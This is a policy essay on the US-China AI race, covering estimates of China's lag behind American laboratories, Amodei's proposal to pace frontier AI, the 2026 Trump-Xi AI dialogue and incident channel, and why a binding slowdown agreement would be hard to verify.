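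The missile gap was also unusually easy to disprove, because satellites can photograph launch pads. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training an AGI or answering customers' questions. A mistaken belief in an AGI gap could therefore last much longer than the four years that belief in the missile gap did.

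## Whether China would slow down if the United States did

Americans who oppose a slowdown usually assume China would keep going at the same speed until it took the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this a common intuition and argues against it.

Whether China would slow down depends on what kind of slowdown the United States undertook. For example, every American laboratory might stop training models better than today's best for a year, in a way foreigners could check, while Washington kept its export controls on chips. Chinese laboratories could then stop as well, carry on, or speed up. They might choose differently if the American laboratories only delayed their releases, or if Beijing suspected a trick.

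### Stop, carry on or speed up

An American pause would remove one reason for China to build AGI, the fear that the Americans will have it first. In the racing game with a 20% chance of losing control, a country builds only if it is fairly sure that its rival will, so it would hold back if it could verify that its rival had paused. Stopping would also probably interfere little with Beijing's dated targets for AI, which are about adoption. Chinese companies could probably meet most of them with today's models.

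For China to slow down too, its leaders would have to consider AGI so dangerous that they didn't want it even if nobody else had it. Nothing they have required of their laboratories suggests that they do. They would also have to order the laboratories to slow down. Liang Wenfeng wants AGI for its own sake, and Z.ai has raised money for its next models, so neither would stop just because Anthropic had. Rivals don't always match each other's restraint, either. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and in February 1987 the Soviets started again.

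Chinese laboratories might instead carry on more slowly, because they would have nobody to follow. ChinaTalk calls following American laboratories "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another, where there is less wind. Besides distilling American models, Chinese laboratories use methods that American ones have already proved, train on the same practice tasks and datasets at a lower price, and read American researchers' blog posts. Spies can also steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven.

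By that estimate, Chinese laboratories gain about seven months by following American ones. If the Americans stopped, Chinese laboratories could keep learning from models that were already out, but they would learn less as they approached the level of the best ones. They might well nearly catch up and then find it much harder to get ahead.

China might also speed up. Officials who had thought China couldn't take the lead might decide it was now worth paying to try, and order companies to pool their chips. American chipmakers with fewer customers at home would press harder for permission to sell to China. But Beijing still shows no sign of stockpiling chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200.

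If the United States slowed down, China seems most likely to continue developing AI at a slower pace, at least for the first several months. It might add restrictions later, since it has tended to tighten its rules on technology when its leaders felt strong, and they would feel stronger once Chinese laboratories had caught up.

### How much time a lead buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing AI partly because, he said, it had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He explicitly allowed companies to keep training models, as Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*, so he wasn't asking for a halt. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then global coordination.

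Competition from China limits the second step. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that aren't pacing themselves "will pull ahead".

If China lags the United States by seven months and the frontier rises by 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which is close to the recent rate, the gap is 15 × 7/12, or 8.75 points. If the United States stopped completely and China kept gaining 15 points a year, China would catch up in seven months. At half that rate, it would take 14 months.

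| | China at full speed (15 points a year) | China at half speed (7.5 points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | Level after 7 months | Level after 14 months |
| **US at half speed** | Level after 14 months | Gap stays at 8.75 points |
| **US at full speed** | Gap stays at 8.75 points | Gap grows by 7.5 points a year |

If China doesn't slow down at all, the United States could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14 before losing a seven-month lead. If both countries work at half speed, the gap in points stays the same, but China needs 14 months to gain that many points. Newspapers could then report that the American lead had doubled in months, even though neither country had gained on the other.

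Drafting makes the left-hand column doubtful, because if Chinese laboratories slow down as they run out of American work to learn from, the American lead would last longer than Amodei's rule implies. The arithmetic could also overstate the American advantage, because it assumes steady progress. If AI began to speed up its own development, a Chinese laboratory that caught up during a pause might soon pull ahead.

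American laboratories could also give up a lot of computing power without falling far behind, because each step up in capability takes several times as much as the one before. If each step took ten times as much, for example, a laboratory that gave up half of its computing power would fall back by about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30). ChinaTalk expects the US to lose a sizable part of its lead, but probably not all of it, if it limits computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research.

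Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the number of months matters less than the number of chips. The US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI gets better at research, a country with more chips can run more copies of its models as researchers and try more experiments at once. Parrack considers whether China could offset this advantage by pooling its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If three American companies split the US total equally, each would still have three times as much computing power as all of China. A more serious objection is that export controls might fail, because the US advantage partly depends on them.

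Delaying releases is different from slowing development, since American laboratories would keep improving their models in private. Suppose following American laboratories saves Chinese ones six months, and the Americans hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might hardly change, and ChinaTalk suggests it might even widen. But the public would see only released models, and the best Chinese one could match the best American one. People would probably conclude that the United States had lost the race because of the policy.

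Ordinary safety rules would set the United States back much less than any of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the American lead is too small for us to be sure they would shrink it. That's a good answer to people who cite China as a reason to oppose every test or report, but it doesn't settle how far a pause would set the country back.

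### A lead without a number

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. People in Washington told Qian much the same, saying they wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation first so that the US would be comfortable with pacing later. None could say how large a lead would be enough, so she infers from Washington's policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

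If the United States always wants a larger lead over China, it will never use that lead to slow down. Somebody who thinks seven months is too little can say the same at 14, and one way to get to 14 is to speed up American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, which is what Amodei wants to slow. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any regulation of speed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he also asks which capabilities the lead should be in and how long it has to last.

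A sensible way to decide how large a lead the US needs is to start with how long the safety work would take. If researchers needed six months without new models to finish a set of tests, the US would need a six-month lead, plus a margin for errors in measuring the Chinese lag. On the figures above, it has roughly that lead. But it is hard to predict how long safety research will take, and a laboratory that found something frightening in month five would want more time.

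Bauschard also asks how China would react if the US did get an overwhelming advantage. China has loosened its rules before when it felt behind. If it did so again, Americans would have more time to make their own AI safe, but the rival catching up with them would be more reckless.

### What Beijing said to Amodei

Beijing's first responses to the pacing proposal were hostile. Besides the foreign ministry's charge of "fearmongering", *China Daily* called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit", as the Trivium China Podcast reported. The *Global Times* said he wanted "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

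Kendra Schaefer said on the podcast that a Chinese diplomatic statement had also rejected the idea of a coordinated slowdown. Her description sounds firmer than Sheehan and Zhuang's account of the official replies, but the two are compatible if Chinese diplomats turned down the proposal without saying much about its merits.

In Schaefer's reading, China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. An official could consistently believe that AI may escape human control and that the country with the most advanced models should deal with that risk first. He would then hear Amodei's proposal as a request that China stay behind for everyone's safety.

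The United States and China had a similar dispute over climate change. China argued for years that rich countries had emitted the most and should cut first. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. Each government could point to the other as its reason for waiting, and they did not announce targets together until 2014. If an agreement on AI took as long, it would probably come too late to slow AI development.

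The US government also said no to Amodei, so China had rejected an offer that the US government had never made. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and according to Schaefer his administration argued that the US couldn't slow down because China wasn't slowing down.

### Talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to end export controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) thought a second attempt could go better because Chinese institutions had begun testing for extreme risks themselves. He advised both sides to discuss how to test models and to reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which the US would relax its controls in return for Chinese safety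 promises.

His article appeared the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). American media had reported a more specific agenda, which according to The Wire China covered unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed that agenda. Beijing did confirm that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

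Xi visited Washington in late September. At talks before the visit, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's record of the summit, which Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, describes, has Xi telling Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

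| | White House, September 25 | State Council, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Readers who see only the American version, and don't know Trump's habit of using that term for AI, could think the two countries had begun negotiating over machines far smarter than people.

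Neither side had promised any restraint. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It also wasn't clear which incidents the incident channel would cover or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

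Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that each government should notify the other when an AI agent breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Kyle Chan, who also spoke to VOA, expected the governments to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

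Schaefer doubts that China would use such a channel after a serious accident of its own. She thinks its handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information about what had happened. She also thinks that only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about letting companies release open-weight models. If she is right about both, an accident could make China much stricter at home without foreigners learning why.

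In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, which is close to what Singer had recommended in May.

The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Trump told the summit that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Back in Washington the next day, he said superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would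 negotiate them, or how they would apply.

China's record of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't go as far. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* shows that this is a single sentence in a text that also covers Taiwan and trade. The White House hadn't published its own record when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

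Bessent also claimed that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement. Such an agreement would extend the promise Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024 that people, not AI, would control the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how to check compliance. The governments were also still working out the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

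### Why a binding agreement would be hard

A limit on frontier training would be hard to enforce, because even inspectors inside a data centre would struggle to tell training from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so much of the computation goes into running the model, as it does when serving customers. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the two apart might see the model itself, which both governments want to protect. The limit would also have to fall over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

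The 1963 nuclear test ban offers some hope. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A similar agreement on AI might limit the building of very large data centres, which satellites can see, and leave work that is harder to detect for later. It would be weak, but governments could agree to it without trusting each other much.

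A pause would be easy to break, because a laboratory would keep its chips, staff and half-finished models and could start again the same day. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with almost no warning and carried out dozens of tests within about two months.

A mutual freeze would protect the United States from cheating better than it would protect China. If both countries froze at today's levels and China secretly restarted, it would need about seven months at full speed to catch up, which would give the United States some time to notice. If the United States secretly restarted, it would extend its lead immediately. A freeze would also keep China in second place. Beijing could therefore reject one even if it feared AI as much as anyone in San Francisco does.

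A common ceiling would suit Beijing better. If both countries promised not to go beyond today's best American model, American laboratories would have to stop advancing at once, while Chinese ones could keep improving their models for seven months or more before reaching the limit. This would meet the Chinese objection, but an American president would have to explain to Congress why he was helping China catch up. Some Americans would call that losing, even if the alternative was for both countries to keep building systems neither could control.

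Distrust makes each of these problems worse. Chinese officials have seen the United States tighten its chip controls days before a friendly summit, and American officials remember that China came to Geneva to talk about chips. Chris McGuire told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. He thought the modest results of September might already be near the most the relationship could bear.

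Trump's position is also a problem, because a president who opposes regulating American laboratories can't credibly promise that they will obey a joint limit. That could change after he leaves office, or under pressure from Congress, where Democrats won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. China would have to judge whether a new American government would keep its predecessor's promise.

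### What the talks reveal about AGI

The talks haven't tested whether China would restrain AGI because, as far as the public record shows, nobody has asked it to. The two governments discussed misuse, accidents, weapons and testing. The best-known call for a slowdown came from Amodei, the head of an American company, and the US president had rejected it. People who say that China has refused to slow down are citing its answer to Amodei, which is weak evidence of how it would answer a US government that had already stopped American laboratories.

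Xi gives up nothing by endorsing human control, so his statements don't show that China is willing to slow down either. The Party wants its army to obey it, so it would want people in charge of military decisions even if it had no fear of AGI.

China's conduct shows that it will discuss the dangers of AI without first winning concessions on chips, which it apparently wasn't prepared to do in 2024. It went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting right after the new controls, and its record of the meeting doesn't mention chips. This could mean that its leaders now take the dangers more seriously. But they also had a tariff truce to protect, which expires on January 10, 2027, and a quarrel over AI could have endangered it.

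A US proposal for a common limit on AI models would test China's willingness to slow down better than another summit would, even if the limit never took effect. If Beijing refused a limit above anything its laboratories had built, without objecting to how inspectors would check it, that would be strong evidence that it wanted to go further. Acceptance would be weaker evidence that Beijing was willing to stop, because the limit would not constrain Chinese developers until their models came close to it.
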